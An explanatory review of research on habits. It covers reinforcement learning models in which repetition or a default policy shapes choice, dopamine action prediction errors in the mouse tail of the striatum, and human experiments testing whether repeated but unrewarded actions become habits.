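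Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested 200 people on new tasks in which they learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. If two pictures share a correct key, the formula predicts that mistakes on the third picture will favor that key, whereas an ordinary softmax rule predicts that they will be split evenly between the two wrong keys. People did favor frequent keys, and more so under time pressure or a heavier memory load. This is better evidence than the earlier fits because the predictions came before the data.

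This bias may not be the same as a habit, though. P(a) measures how often an action is taken across all situations, while Thorndike's law of exercise and the habit strengths in the previous section concern an action in one situation. An agent with a different strong habit for every situation would have a complex policy, which the information penalty discourages. The theory explains why people carry a common action over to situations where it doesn't fit, but it explains less well why a particular cue triggers its own response, unless the "situations" are the passing details within one familiar setting, such as a rat's box.

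### A learning algorithm with an adjustable default

*Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) turns the same trade-off into a reinforcement learning algorithm. Many existing algorithms add a reward for randomness, which pulls the policy toward taking every action equally often. This helps an agent explore, but it wastes effort if some actions are rarely useful. The new algorithm instead pulls the policy toward ρ, a default policy that reflects what the agent usually does, regardless of the situation.

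The agent learns ρ while it learns its values. At each step,

ρ(a) increases by α × (π(a|s) − ρ(a))

where α is a small learning rate. This is almost the update rule for habit strengths, except that it uses the probability of the action instead of the action taken, and keeps one record for all situations. The agent also draws its exploratory actions from ρ. During training β rises, so the pull of the default policy fades as the value estimates improve. In a small problem where the agent can store every value in a table, it ends up as an ordinary reward-driven learner.

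In a simulated corridor with the goal at the right end, this agent learned to go right faster than two comparison agents, one with no such pull and one with a pull toward randomness. In a square grid where it had to go left exactly once to reach the goal, it did about as well as the others. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested it on 19 Atari video games. After 50 million steps, its median score was about 30% higher than that of the agent with a pull toward randomness and about 50% higher than that of the unmodified agent. It had the best peak score in 11 games, but in *Alien* it reached only 40% of the human score, while the unmodified agent reached 102%.

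Better exploration explains only a small part of the gain. When the researchers let the comparison agent explore with its own common actions, its scores on eight of the games rose slightly but stayed below those of the new algorithm. Most of the gain came from how the default policy changes the values the agent learns. The benefit is therefore faster learning, since the neural network does the same amount of computation per action whichever policy the agent follows.

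*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that also penalizes the agent for the complexity of the default policy itself.

### Past choices as a guide when values are uncertain

Schwöbel, Markovic and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing control*, derive a similar formula from Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior (what someone believed beforehand) with a likelihood (how well each possibility fits the evidence). In their model, an action's prior comes from how often the agent has taken it in the current context. Its likelihood comes from planning and is higher for actions expected to bring more reward. The agent multiplies the two and picks an action at random, with probability proportional to the product.

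This removes the need for the separate arbiter in *Habits without values*. Suppose the agent has taken A often enough for the prior to favour it three to one. If planning favours B nine to one, the agent takes A only 25% of the time. If planning favours B by just three to two, the agent takes A 67% of the time. The habit is equally strong in both cases, but it has more influence when planning gives a less definite answer. Unlike P(a) in the compression argument, the prior is also specific to a context, which makes it closer to the usual meaning of habit.

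In the model, an agent's starting counts determine how quickly it learns habits. A strong habit learner starts with a count of 1 for each of two actions, and a weak one starts with 100 for each. If an action's prior is its share of the counts, then after an agent chooses the same action 20 times, that action's prior is 95% for the strong learner and 55% for the weak one.

Schwöbel and colleagues simulated both learners with two levers. One lever gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these probabilities swapped after 100 trials. The figures below come from one run of each learner.

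| Choices of the better lever | Strong habit learner | Weak habit learner |
|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 94% | 80% |
| First 15 trials after the swap | 7% | 47% |
| Trials 116 to 200 | 92% | 78% |

The strong habit learner did better than the weak one except just after the swap. Part of its advantage arises because both agents pick actions at random in proportion to their estimates, so the weak learner keeps trying the worse lever long after it has learned which one is better. Schwöbel and colleagues note that the prior acts much like a change in how decisively the agent chooses. An agent that always took the action with the higher estimated value would probably do about as well as the strong habit learner before the swap, without any habit.

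An agent's past choices are evidence of which action is better if each choice reflects a fresh judgment. Suppose a planner picks the better of two actions 60% of the time and its errors are independent. The action it picked most often in 25 attempts is then the better one about 85% of the time, so the record of past choices is more reliable than the next plan. If the planner makes the same mistake every time, the record adds nothing. Once the prior begins to influence choices, they are no longer independent, and the agent counts its habit as further evidence for that habit.

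### Learning from another controller's actions

The remaining argument applies when the learner does not choose all of its actions. *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies* (Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, 2022) models the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures that help select actions but share control of the body with other regions. A robot that learns while a person or a planner steers it must also learn from actions it did not choose.

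In the model, an action is a number, such as a force, and μ is the learner's typical action in the current situation. A standard learner keeps an estimate V of the reward it can expect in that situation. After taking action a and getting reward r, it changes μ in proportion to (r − V) × (a − μ), so μ moves toward actions that earn more reward than expected.

This works badly when someone else is in control. Suppose an expert always applies a force of 1 and always earns 1. The learner sees only the expert's results, so V soon reaches 1 and the reward prediction error falls to zero. μ then stops changing, even if the learner's typical force is far from 1. The learner has learned how good the situation is when the expert is in control, without learning what the expert does.

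Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar fix this by assuming that the value of an action falls with its distance from the learner's typical action:

Q(s,a) = V(s) − (a − μ)² / σ²

Here σ sets how quickly the value falls. For a single action with no later consequences, the difference between the actual reward and this prediction is

r − Q(s,a) = (r − V) + (a − μ)² / σ²

The first part is the ordinary reward prediction error. The added term, called action surprise, is the square of the model's action prediction error, a − μ, so it measures how unusual an action was but not in which direction. The learner uses the combined error to update both V and μ. For actions with later consequences, the reward prediction error also includes the estimated value of the next situation. The result is an approximate form of Q-learning, a standard method for learning from actions that another policy chose.

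Suppose μ is 0, V is 1, σ is 1, and the expert applies a force of 1. The learner predicts a reward of 0 for such an unusual action. If the reward is 1, the error is +1 and μ moves toward the expert's action. If the reward is 0, it matches the prediction and μ doesn't move. If the reward is −1, μ moves away. The action prediction error makes it possible to learn from the expert, but the reward still determines whether and in which direction μ moves, so this is not repetition learning in the strict sense.

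The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks, moving to a target in an open square and reaching with a two-jointed arm. When another controller chose every action, learners that used only the reward prediction error failed completely. The learner with action surprise mastered both tasks whether the controller was an expert, partly trained or random. Its success with the random controller shows that it was not merely copying, since that controller had no skill to copy. It also did slightly better than the standard learner when there was no other controller.

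In a variant, Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar gave action surprise more weight in updating μ than in updating V. The extra weight pushes μ toward whatever action the agent took, regardless of reward. This part amounts to repetition learning. It sped up learning when the other controller was an expert, but would presumably be harmful with a bad one. The assumption about how value falls with distance is also strong, because it gives each situation a single best action. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar describe the exact form of the surprise term as somewhat arbitrary.

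### Poor early choices and a changing world

Each of these arguments relies on reward to make the repeated actions worth repeating. In the compression argument, P(a) is how often the best policy takes each action, which the agent cannot work out without Q. In the earlier example with β at 2, bad early choices might leave an agent taking A only 1% of the time. If it knows the payoffs, successive rounds of the alternation raise that figure to 6%, 30%, 69% and 87%. If it treats both actions as equally good, the formula reduces to π(a|s) = P(a) and the agent stays at 1% indefinitely, no better off than the agent in the previous section that learned by repetition alone.

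A real learner falls between these cases, because it has to try an action to learn that action's value. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm could fail if an action is useful once but brings a penalty most of the time. The default policy may then give the action such a low probability that the agent never discovers it can be useful. They suggest mixing in some uniformly random exploration.

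Repetition may also compensate for poor learning from reward, though improving that learning may help more. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* reports simulations of a model fitted to mice's choices. The simulated mice earned less reward when they perseverated much more or much less than the real mice, which suggests that the real mice's habit of repeating was useful. But the simulated mice earned even more when they gave reward more weight and learned about it more slowly, and perseveration then brought no further benefit. Similarly, *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* cites work in which an optimistic bias in learning from reward outperformed perseveration in a wide range of two-option tasks.

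A change in the world is harder to handle. In the earlier example, an agent with β below 2.20 should never take B. If the common situation then becomes rare and the rare one common, the agent should always take B, but under the formula it never does because P(B) is zero. Its reward falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Any small chance of taking B would let the agent recover, but would lower its reward somewhat while the world is stable.

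In the simulations by Schwöbel and colleagues, a strong habit learner with 1,000 or more trials of training failed to switch levers within 100 trials of the swap. Unreliable rewards also prolonged the old habit, because the agent took longer to detect the change and its planning was less conclusive. So although uncertainty makes a prior useful, it also makes an outdated prior harder to correct.

The model limits the damage by storing a separate prior for each context. When the original payoffs returned, agents recognised them within about three trials and went back to the old habit. They chose the better lever 94% of the time, compared with 87% when they first encountered those payoffs. Separate priors help an agent that moves between familiar contexts, but not one that enters a new context.

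## Experiments on mice: a dopamine signal for repeated actions

An animal that learns by repetition needs a signal of how unexpected its own actions are. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) report that the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger between neurons, provides such a signal in mice. Dopamine is best known for carrying the reward prediction error, but many dopamine neurons respond to movement instead. Neuroscientists mostly assumed that this activity starts a movement or makes it more vigorous. If the habit-strength model is right, this activity could instead be an action prediction error, which strengthens the animal's tendency to repeat whatever it has just done.

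The team, led by Marcus Stephenson-Jones at University College London, studied the tail of the striatum. The striatum is the main input region of the basal ganglia, and the tail is its rearmost part. The tail receives signals from the brain's hearing areas, and its dopamine comes from neurons that respond to movement. For comparison, the team also recorded from the ventral striatum, where dopamine follows the reward prediction error.

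### The tone-sorting task and the effects of damage

A thirsty mouse starts each trial by poking its nose into a central port. It hears half a second of short, overlapping tones, either mostly low (5 to 10 kHz) or mostly high (20 to 40 kHz). One kind of sound means that the left port will deliver a drop of water, and the other means that the right port will. In the easy version, 98% of the tones come from one range. A harder version uses seven mixtures of low and high tones. During early training, the program adjusts the rewarded side whenever a mouse begins to favour one port, so a mouse can do well only by learning which movement goes with which sound.

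Greenstreet and colleagues first injected a drug into five expert mice to temporarily switch off the tail of the striatum, and the mice's choices became much less accurate. The same drug had no significant effect when injected into the dorsomedial striatum, a neighbouring region that researchers associate with goal-directed control.

The team then damaged the tail before training began. The effect sizes below are values of Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a value of 0.8 large.

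| Damage before training | Damaged mice | Control mice | Drop in fastest learning rate | Drop in best performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells of the tail | 11 | 10 | 2.04 | 1.70 |
| Dopamine neurons that supply the tail | 9 | 5 | 1.71 | 2.39 |

The mice without dopamine in the tail of the striatum moved between ports as quickly as the controls and waited no longer between trials, so sluggishness cannot explain their poor learning. Another drug, which blocks a receptor that synapses need to change, slowed learning when the team infused it into the tail during training. It did not affect mice that had already learned the task. Together with the first experiment, this suggests that the tail both stores the link between sound and movement and uses it.

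The damaged mice still learned, but more slowly and less well. The experimenters knew which mice were damaged, and experiments with groups this small tend to overestimate effects, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their magnitude.

### What dopamine in the tail responds to

To record dopamine, the team gave mice a protein that glows when dopamine binds to it and measured the glow through an optical fibre. In the ventral striatum of seven mice, dopamine rose when water arrived and dipped when it did not. In the tail of the striatum, recorded in ten mice, the largest response came as the mouse left the central port, and it was stronger when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the fibre. Turns in an open arena produced a similar response, and larger turns produced more dopamine.

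An action prediction error should shrink as the sound comes to predict the movement, whereas a pure movement signal would stay the same size however well the mouse knew the task. In nine mice, the dopamine response in the tail of the striatum was smaller in the last training session than in the first (d = 1.19). Mice also change how they move as they practise, but the decline remained after Greenstreet and colleagues removed the part that speed and turning angle could explain. In six mice, the response was also smaller on trials where the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound (d = 1.72).

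The next test replaced one of the two learned sounds with white noise partway through a session, and the mouse had to respond to the noise with the old movement. Dopamine during that movement increased in six mice (d = 1.81). The theory predicts this increase because the mice had not yet learned to associate the noise with the movement. The noise alone produced no significant dopamine response when the mice heard it in an open arena.

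The result from silent trials fits the theory less well. When the team played no sound on some trials with expert mice, the dopamine response to the movement did not change significantly. Greenstreet and colleagues take this as evidence that the signal does not depend on sound. But silence should predict the movement no better than white noise does, so a simple version of the theory also predicts a larger response on silent trials. The mice may have learned what silence meant, since it replaced only one of the two sounds.

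The signal also has to be independent of reward. On a random tenth of trials the mice received three times the usual amount of water, and on another tenth they received none. *Action prediction error* (2024), the preprint of the same work, reports that neither change significantly affected dopamine in the tail of the striatum in six mice (p = 0.54 and 0.84), although both had a clear effect in the ventral striatum. Making one port consistently more valuable also had no significant effect on the tail's response to movement (p = 0.26), but with only five mice, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of expected reward.

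The team also excluded eight mice because their recordings showed responses to reward, which earlier studies had not found in the tail of the striatum. Imaging of six of these mice confirmed that the fibres had missed the tail. This check is reasonable, but the finding that the tail does not respond to reward still depends somewhat on excluding mice whose recordings showed such responses.

### Stimulating the signal artificially

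Recordings alone cannot show whether dopamine in the tail of the striatum causes learning, so Greenstreet and colleagues used light to trigger dopamine release there on one side of the brain. After 150 ordinary trials, they turned on the light as the mouse poked the central port, on trials where the sound indicated a movement to the side opposite the stimulation. In other sessions, they turned it on when the mouse reached a side port, which is when reward normally arrives.

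| Place and time of stimulation | Light power | Mice | Bias in choices (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail, at the central port | 4 mW | 10 | 1.46 |
| Tail, at the central port | 8 mW | 7 | 2.07 |
| Ventral striatum, at the central port | 4 mW | 8 | −0.19 |
| Ventral striatum, at the central port | 8 mW | 5 | 0.19 |
| Tail, at the side port | 4 mW | 10 | 0.40 |
| Tail, at the side port | 8 mW | 6 | 0.05 |

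Only the first two biases were statistically significant. Over the session, the mice increasingly chose the side opposite the stimulation. The light did not push them to that side on the same trial, so the effect looks like learning.

Stimulating the tail of the striatum did not act as a reward either. When mice could choose freely, stimulating the ventral striatum drew them to the stimulated port, but stimulating the tail of the striatum did not. They also neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received this stimulation. In an open arena, it neither started nor changed their movements.

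Mice were more likely to repeat a choice on the next trial after a larger natural dopamine response in the tail of the striatum (d = 2.01, four mice). Their path on the next trial was also more similar to the previous one (d = 1.24, six mice). These correlations are weaker evidence than the stimulation results, but they suggest that normal amounts of dopamine have the same effect.

### A simulated learner with two controllers

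Greenstreet and colleagues built a simulation to see how learning from reward and learning by repetition might work together. The learner hears one of two sounds and chooses left or right. Its value controller has two parts. A "critic" stores V, the reward it expects after each sound, and an "actor" stores a weight for each pairing of sound and action. After each choice, the actor's weight for the pairing just used changes by

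0.04 × (r − V)

where r is 1 if the choice was correct and 0 otherwise. The repetition controller, which stands for the tail, has its own weight for each pairing. That weight changes by

0.02 × (1 − p)

where p is how strongly the controller predicted the action. The learner adds the two weights for each action, adds some random noise, and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose V is 0.5 and p is still close to zero. A correct choice raises the actor's weight by 0.02, and a wrong one lowers it by 0.02. The repetition controller's weight rises by about 0.02 in both cases. If the learner is right half the time, the repetition controller strengthens right and wrong pairings equally often. Once the learner is right 80% of the time, the controller strengthens the right pairing four times as often as the wrong one.

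This explains the main results of the simulation. The repetition controller alone stayed at chance, about 50% correct, for the same reason that habit strengths alone cannot find the better of two levers. The value controller alone learned the task. At first, the two together learned no faster than the value controller alone, but they pulled ahead once the learner had begun to favour the correct responses.

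In the simulation, repetition usefully speeds up learning that reward has already started. It is unclear whether repetition is the best way to get this benefit, because a value controller that learned faster or chose with less noise might do as well in a task whose rules never change. The same caveat applies to Schwöbel and colleagues' strong habit learner.

Greenstreet and colleagues see stability as the main advantage of the repetition controller. The actions it copied were mostly taken in pursuit of reward, so it stores what was worth doing over the long term, and a brief spell of bad luck does not erase it. They cite work on monkeys in which similar associations lasted more than 100 days without further reward.

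### How control passes to the repetition controller

In the simulation, control moves from the actor to the repetition controller without an arbiter. At each step, the actor's weights lose about 1% of what they have gained above their starting level. Early in training, reward prediction errors are large enough to make up for this loss. Once the critic predicts the reward correctly, the errors vanish, and the actor loses half of what it has learned in about 69 further steps. The repetition controller's weights do not decay, so it ends up making the choices.

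Switching off each controller at different times confirmed the handover. After 30 steps the learner depended on the actor, but by step 1,000 it depended on the repetition controller and had little else to guide its choices.

The researchers then ran the corresponding experiment on mice, using light to silence one of the two main types of output neuron in the tail of the striatum on a fraction of trials throughout training. Early on, this had no significant effect. The effect began to grow consistently once the mice were choosing correctly on more than about 65% of trials, and it was largest in experts. Mice with damage to this region also fell behind at about this stage. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), Stephenson-Jones says the two groups diverged at 60 to 70% correct, after which normal mice improved rapidly and those with damage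 continued at their earlier, steady pace.

The model also offers an explanation for why silencing the tail of the striatum badly disrupts an expert mouse's choices, even though a mouse that never had a working tail of the striatum can learn much of the task. In the model, the expert's actor has already lost what it learned by the time the tail is silenced. The other mouse keeps making mistakes, so its reward prediction errors never disappear and presumably keep refreshing its actor.

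Even so, the 65% threshold is only modest evidence for learning by repetition, because any region that stores the link between sound and movement would matter little before the mouse had learned it, even if the region learned it from reward. The analysis also left out 4 of 17 implants because silencing there never produced a significant bias, which may have made the trend look clearer. The main evidence that the tail learns by repetition comes from the recordings and the stimulation. The handover also depends on an assumption that the actor forgets and the repetition controller does not. The researchers chose this assumption because it fitted earlier findings about the striatum.

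### Threat, sound or action?

Other laboratories have found that air puffs, loud noises and other threats raise dopamine in the tail of the striatum. They proposed that this dopamine signals a threat prediction error, the difference between the threat an animal meets and the threat it expected.

*Dopamine prediction error signaling in a unique nigrostriatal circuit* (Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) strongly supports this view. The researchers played 13 mice a tone followed by a mild foot shock. Over five pairings, the response of dopamine fibres in the tail of the striatum to the shock fell, and their response to the tone rose. In trained mice, a shock without warning produced a larger response than one that followed the tone. Ten mice whose dopamine neurons projecting to the tail of the striatum had been destroyed froze less at the tone than 12 controls did, so they had learned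 less fear.

A shock also makes a mouse move unexpectedly, so an action prediction error might explain the response to the shock. It does not easily explain the growing response to the tone, since the mice increasingly held still when they heard it.

Zafiri and colleagues also found that mice did not need these neurons to associate a cue with reward. This seems to conflict with the tone-sorting results, but the two tasks may require different kinds of learning. A mouse can learn that a sound means food without learning to turn left when it hears the sound.

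Greenstreet and colleagues also found threat responses in the tail, in some of the same mice, when they showed the animals an expanding dark shape overhead. But they object that artificial dopamine release in the tail did not make mice avoid anything, even at a higher power than was needed to bias choices. If the signal meant only "threat", triggering it before a movement should not have made that movement more common. They suggest that two groups of neurons supply the tail, one for threat and one for action, and cite evidence that threat and acceleration activate genetically different dopamine neurons. That would explain the recordings, but not why stimulation had no unpleasant effect, since the light presumably activated both groups.

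Another possibility is that the signal concerns sound. Bano, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory Prediction Error signals in Tail of the Striatum Dopamine*, trained mice to detect sounds whose probability changed without warning. Dopamine in the tail rose after a sound, more for louder sounds and less for expected ones. This is hard to reconcile with the tone-sorting experiments, which found no significant response to sound. Mice in the detection task, unlike those in the tone-sorting experiments, had to judge whether there was a sound at all, which may have made its arrival more important.

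Dopamine also signals prediction errors without reward outside the tail of the striatum. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played rats pairs of neutral cues that led to no reward. In two other parts of the striatum, dopamine responses to the second cue of a pair shrank faster than responses to the first. When the researchers reversed the order of the cues, the response to the cue that now came first returned at once in one of these parts. Dopamine may therefore signal errors in many kinds of prediction, including predictions of actions.

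Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, try to derive the threat and action signals from a single objective. As in Grau-Moya and colleagues' algorithm, their simulated agent maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a slowly learned default policy. Here the default can differ between situations, and the penalty is proportional to

Σ π(a|s) × ln( π(a|s) / π_d(a|s) )

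where π_d is the default. If the agent now chooses left 90% of the time but the default is still even, this sum is 0.37. When the default has moved to 80% left, it is 0.04. In a simulated two-choice task, the sum fell with practice much as dopamine in the tail did. Mahajan and Seymour propose that dopamine in the tail combines this quantity with threat errors, and that whichever is larger in a given setting dominates the recording.

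Their agent's habits also helped it earn more overall than a standard reward-driven learner, because it kept its old policy during occasional periods when its choices didn't affect the outcome. But its habits are part of its estimate of value, so they don't come from repetition alone.

An experiment could distinguish this account from the original one. Suppose a well-trained mouse turns left 90% of the time after a certain sound, and the default has come to match this behaviour. The penalty is then zero whichever way the mouse turns. The action prediction error is 0.1 for a left turn and 0.9 for a right turn, so only the original theory predicts a burst of dopamine when the mouse turns right. Mahajan and Seymour (2026) return to the problem in *Entropy regularised reinforcement learning reconciles aversive and action prediction errors*.

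Collingwood fitted computer models to the original recordings and found that action prediction errors described dopamine in the tail of the striatum better than reward prediction errors did. This strengthens the case that the signal does not encode reward, but the dispute is now mostly about whether it encodes threat, sound or action.

### What the experiments leave untested

A full action prediction error should be negative when an animal does not take an expected action. Nathaniel Daw, who developed the model of habits as cached values, points out in The Transmitter's *Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits* that the experiments did not show such a dip. Stephenson-Jones replied that holding back a movement often involves tensing muscles, which might produce a positive signal, and that a situation where an animal withholds an expected action would be contrived.

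Under the repetition rule, only a negative error weakens a habit, so the missing dip matters for how habits end. Greenstreet and colleagues never saw dopamine in the tail dip at the time of a movement, and they removed negative errors from the model they compared with their recordings. If the real signal only rises, a new action could become stronger than an old habit, but some other process would have to weaken the old one. Stephenson-Jones similarly suggests dealing with a bad habit by replacing the action consistently enough for a new habit to form on top of the old one.

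The experiments also do not show whether the signal extends beyond the tail of the striatum. Much earlier research on rodent habits concerns the dorsolateral striatum, where dopamine also responds to movement. Greenstreet and colleagues propose that dopamine may carry action prediction errors there too. However, *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) reproduces dopamine responses in that region with a reward prediction error based on the stimulus.

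Nobody has shown that the signal is necessary for habits as the devaluation test defines them. The mice were experts, but the researchers did not devalue the water. When one port gave more reward, the mice shifted slightly toward it, so reward still influenced their choices somewhat. A devaluation test would need a different version of the task, because both ports deliver water and a mouse that has drunk its fill has no reason to prefer either one. If each port delivered a different food, experimenters could devalue one food after long training and compare mice with and without dopamine in the tail of the striatum. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre reported in May 2025 that the team was testing whether habits need the signal.

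Every mouse in the tone-sorting task learned through reward before its choices came to depend on the tail of the striatum. The experiments therefore support the idea that repetition can preserve and strengthen behaviour learned through reward, but they do not test whether a mouse would form a habit from an action that had never been rewarded.

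## Experiments on people: does repetition alone create habits?

People, unlike mice, will repeat a pointless action hundreds of times because an experimenter asks them to, so researchers can test whether an action that has never earned a reward can become a habit. It is harder to tell whether a habit has formed, because the devaluation test, which checks whether an action persists after its reward becomes unwanted, has given confusing results in people.

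### Long training rarely produces habits in the laboratory

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who trained for longer kept pressing a button for a snack even after eating their fill of it. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), Gera, Barak and Schonberg describe this as the only earlier demonstration that habits grow with training in people, and several attempts to repeat it failed. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported that they failed five times to induce habits in people, although overtraining readily produces them in rats.

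These failures don't necessarily mean people stayed goal-directed. Nebe and colleagues describe a replication by Pool and colleagues at several laboratories, in which twelve training sessions over three days had about the same effect as two sessions on one day. Pool and colleagues concluded that most participants were already responding out of habit after two sessions. When Nebe and colleagues ran the two-session version, their participants also kept pressing for a snack after just eating their fill of it, although they now rated it lower.

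A habit that builds slowly through repetition is unlikely to explain why people persist after so little practice. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues that goal-directed actions can look like habits when an experiment does not make the outcome unwanted enough. For example, someone who is full might still press a button to get crisps to eat later.

In other experiments, researchers devalue outcomes by telling participants that they have lost their value. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (Watson, Gladwin and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer game in which vans and scooters carried different ice creams, and players had 600 milliseconds to press a key if they wanted the one on offer. The researchers then changed which ice creams earned points. Players made more mistakes when the correct response was no longer the one they had practised,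 which suggests that the vehicles had come to trigger responses directly. But showing some vehicles three times as often as others did not make players' responses to them less flexible, although players reported that those responses felt more automatic.

### Time pressure can expose old responses

A person may have a habit but not act on it, because goal-directed control has time to overrule it. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes how Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested this idea. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, while the other stopped once they knew the keys, after about 40 trials. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols.

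When people had little time to respond, the group with more practice pressed the old keys more often than the other group. The difference disappeared when they had more than 600 milliseconds. The longer practice had left a tendency that people could suppress if they had time.

However, the result may depend on the test. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reports two experiments with six days of training. When the researchers changed the correct keys, participants pressed the old key less often when they had longer to prepare. Compared with 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of preparation, the rate was about 19 percentage points lower with 0.5 to 0.8 seconds and about 28 points lower with 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. When the researchers devalued outcomes instead, extra time did not reduce habitual responses in this way.

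Changing the keys makes people learn a new rule that conflicts with a well-practised one, and under time pressure the older rule may come to mind first. This is a form of automatic behaviour, but it differs from ignoring what an outcome is worth. These experiments also cannot separate repetition from reward, because the practised keys were the correct ones throughout training.

### A smartphone game that does produce habits

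Gera and colleagues suspected that laboratory sessions were too short and too unlike daily life for habits to form, so they gave participants a smartphone game to play whenever they liked. Each visit took eight to ten seconds and cost one unit of gold. The player landed a spaceship, pressed the screen twice in a fixed order, and found 15 units of gold about one time in three. The gold was worth real money, but only while the player's warehouse had room for it.

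One group of players learned on the third day that the warehouse was full, and two other groups learned this on the tenth day. Further visits that day cost gold and earned nothing. The researchers compared this with a day when the warehouse became only half full.

According to the researchers' statistical model, visits after the warning fell to about 12% of the previous day's level in the group with short training, and to about 23% and 28% in the groups with long training. Longer training therefore made people less sensitive to devaluation, as it does in rats. But most visits stopped in every group, so goal-directed control still had a large influence.

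Other results from the same experiment fit less well with the idea that repetition alone creates habits. The players who visited the game most often adjusted better to the full warehouse, although they had repeated the action more. These players may have been more motivated and paid closer attention, which could have hidden an effect of repetition. The effect of training length also depends on how it is measured, since players' average score for how much they cut their visits hardly differed between short training (0.47) and long training (0.45).

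The game shows that habits can grow over days in ordinary surroundings, but longer training brought both more repetitions and more gold, so it is unclear what makes them grow. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) presents a faster method that produces inflexible responses in about an hour. However, its two versions excluded roughly 50% and 30% of participants, and the method had not yet been compared with other habit tasks or with habits in daily life.

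### Separating repetition from reward

Nebe and colleagues designed two tasks to separate how often people choose something from how much it is worth. The study was a Registered Report, so a journal reviewed the hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected the data. The 220 participants, mostly students in Zurich, trained on five consecutive days. Each task yielded usable data from 213 of them.

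In the Reward Pairs task, people had 800 milliseconds to choose between two geometric shapes. Each shape always earned the same number of points, from 1 to 9. Suppose a pentagon and a circle were both worth 5 points. Each day, the pentagon would appear 30 times beside a 3-point shape and 10 times beside a 7-point shape. The circle would appear 10 times beside the 3-point shape and 30 times beside the 7-point shape. A person who always picked the better shape would therefore choose the pentagon 150 times in five days and the circle 50 times.

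After every choice, the screen showed what both shapes were worth, so people could learn about the circle without choosing it. The researchers excluded anyone who could not correctly report the values of at least half the shapes. On the last day, the pentagon and the circle appeared together for the first time. Someone who cared only about points should have had no preference, whereas someone who had formed a habit should have favoured the pentagon.

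In the Unrewarded Habit task, participants earned no points. On each trial, they saw two abstract figures and had 500 milliseconds to pick the one marked by a blue frame. The on-screen response was the same whichever figure they picked. The frame marked one figure on 80% of trials in one pair, and marked each figure equally often in the other. After 600 training trials with each pair, participants had to choose freely and quickly, without thinking much.

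The table shows how a difference in training affected behaviour in the final test. The percentages are calculated from the researchers' statistical estimates. Each is the chance that a person would pick a figure they had chosen one standard deviation more often than an otherwise equal alternative.

| Effect on the figure chosen more often in training | Reward Pairs | Unrewarded Habit |
|---|---|---|
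| Chance of choosing it (50% means no effect) | 56% (p < 0.001) | 54% (p = 0.039) |
| Speed of choosing it | About 2% faster (p < 0.001) | No significant change (p = 0.22) |
| Change in how much people liked it | No significant change (p = 0.51) | No significant change (p = 0.21) |

Both effects on choice are small. In the Reward Pairs task, a difference of one standard deviation in points raised the chance of choosing the better shape to about 91%. Repetition could sway a choice between equally rewarding options, but it would rarely outweigh a clear difference in reward.

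The Reward Pairs result is statistically strong, but repetition may not be the only cause. The pentagon was usually the better of the two shapes on the screen and the circle was usually the worse, so people may have learned that the pentagon tends to be the better choice. Nebe and colleagues point out that participants cannot have relied only on such relative values, since they also chose shapes worth more points. Relative value could still have had some influence, though the absence of any change in liking counts slightly against this.

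The Unrewarded Habit task avoids this problem but provides weaker evidence. Nebe and colleagues decided in advance that an effect on any one of the three measures would count as support. If repetition had no effect and the measures were independent, at least one would reach significance about 14% of the time. People may also find it rewarding to follow instructions correctly, so the researchers claim only that habits can form without external reward.

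Computer models of people's choices in Reward Pairs gave mixed results. One model learned only from reward, and another also used a record of how often the person had chosen each shape. The planned comparison favoured the reward-only model for 159 people and the combined model for 18, with no clear winner for 36. The researchers estimated that this comparison would misclassify a combined learner as a reward-only learner about a quarter of the time.

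An unplanned comparison strongly favoured a different combined model for 211 of the 213 people. In this model, more weight on repetition necessarily meant less weight on reward. The reversal is puzzling because the new model appears to be a special case of the combined model that did worse in the earlier comparison. The simple preference for frequently chosen shapes is more convincing evidence than either comparison.

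### Different measures of habit do not agree

The same participants also completed three of four established habit tasks, each skipping one of a particular pair to save time. The four were the snack task; a task measuring how much people slowed when they had to switch away from a devalued response; a contingency degradation test, in which rewards also arrived without any action; and a two-step decision task that measures reliance on cached values.

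If all six tasks measured a general tendency to form habits, a person who scored high on one should have scored high on the others. Nebe and colleagues expected correlations of at least 0.5. The largest correlation between choice measures was −0.09, and the largest between measures of response time was 0.20. No task correlated at 0.3 or above in the expected direction with any of three questionnaires about everyday habits. Each established task reproduced its original findings, so the participants were not unusual.

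The tasks may measure different things, or a person may form habits readily in one setting and not in another. The scores may also be too unreliable to correlate with anything, since the researchers did not test the same people twice. In any case, a result from one habit task is weak evidence about the others. Gera and colleagues found a similar mismatch: people who relied more on cached values in a two-step task were more sensitive to devaluation in the smartphone game, not less.

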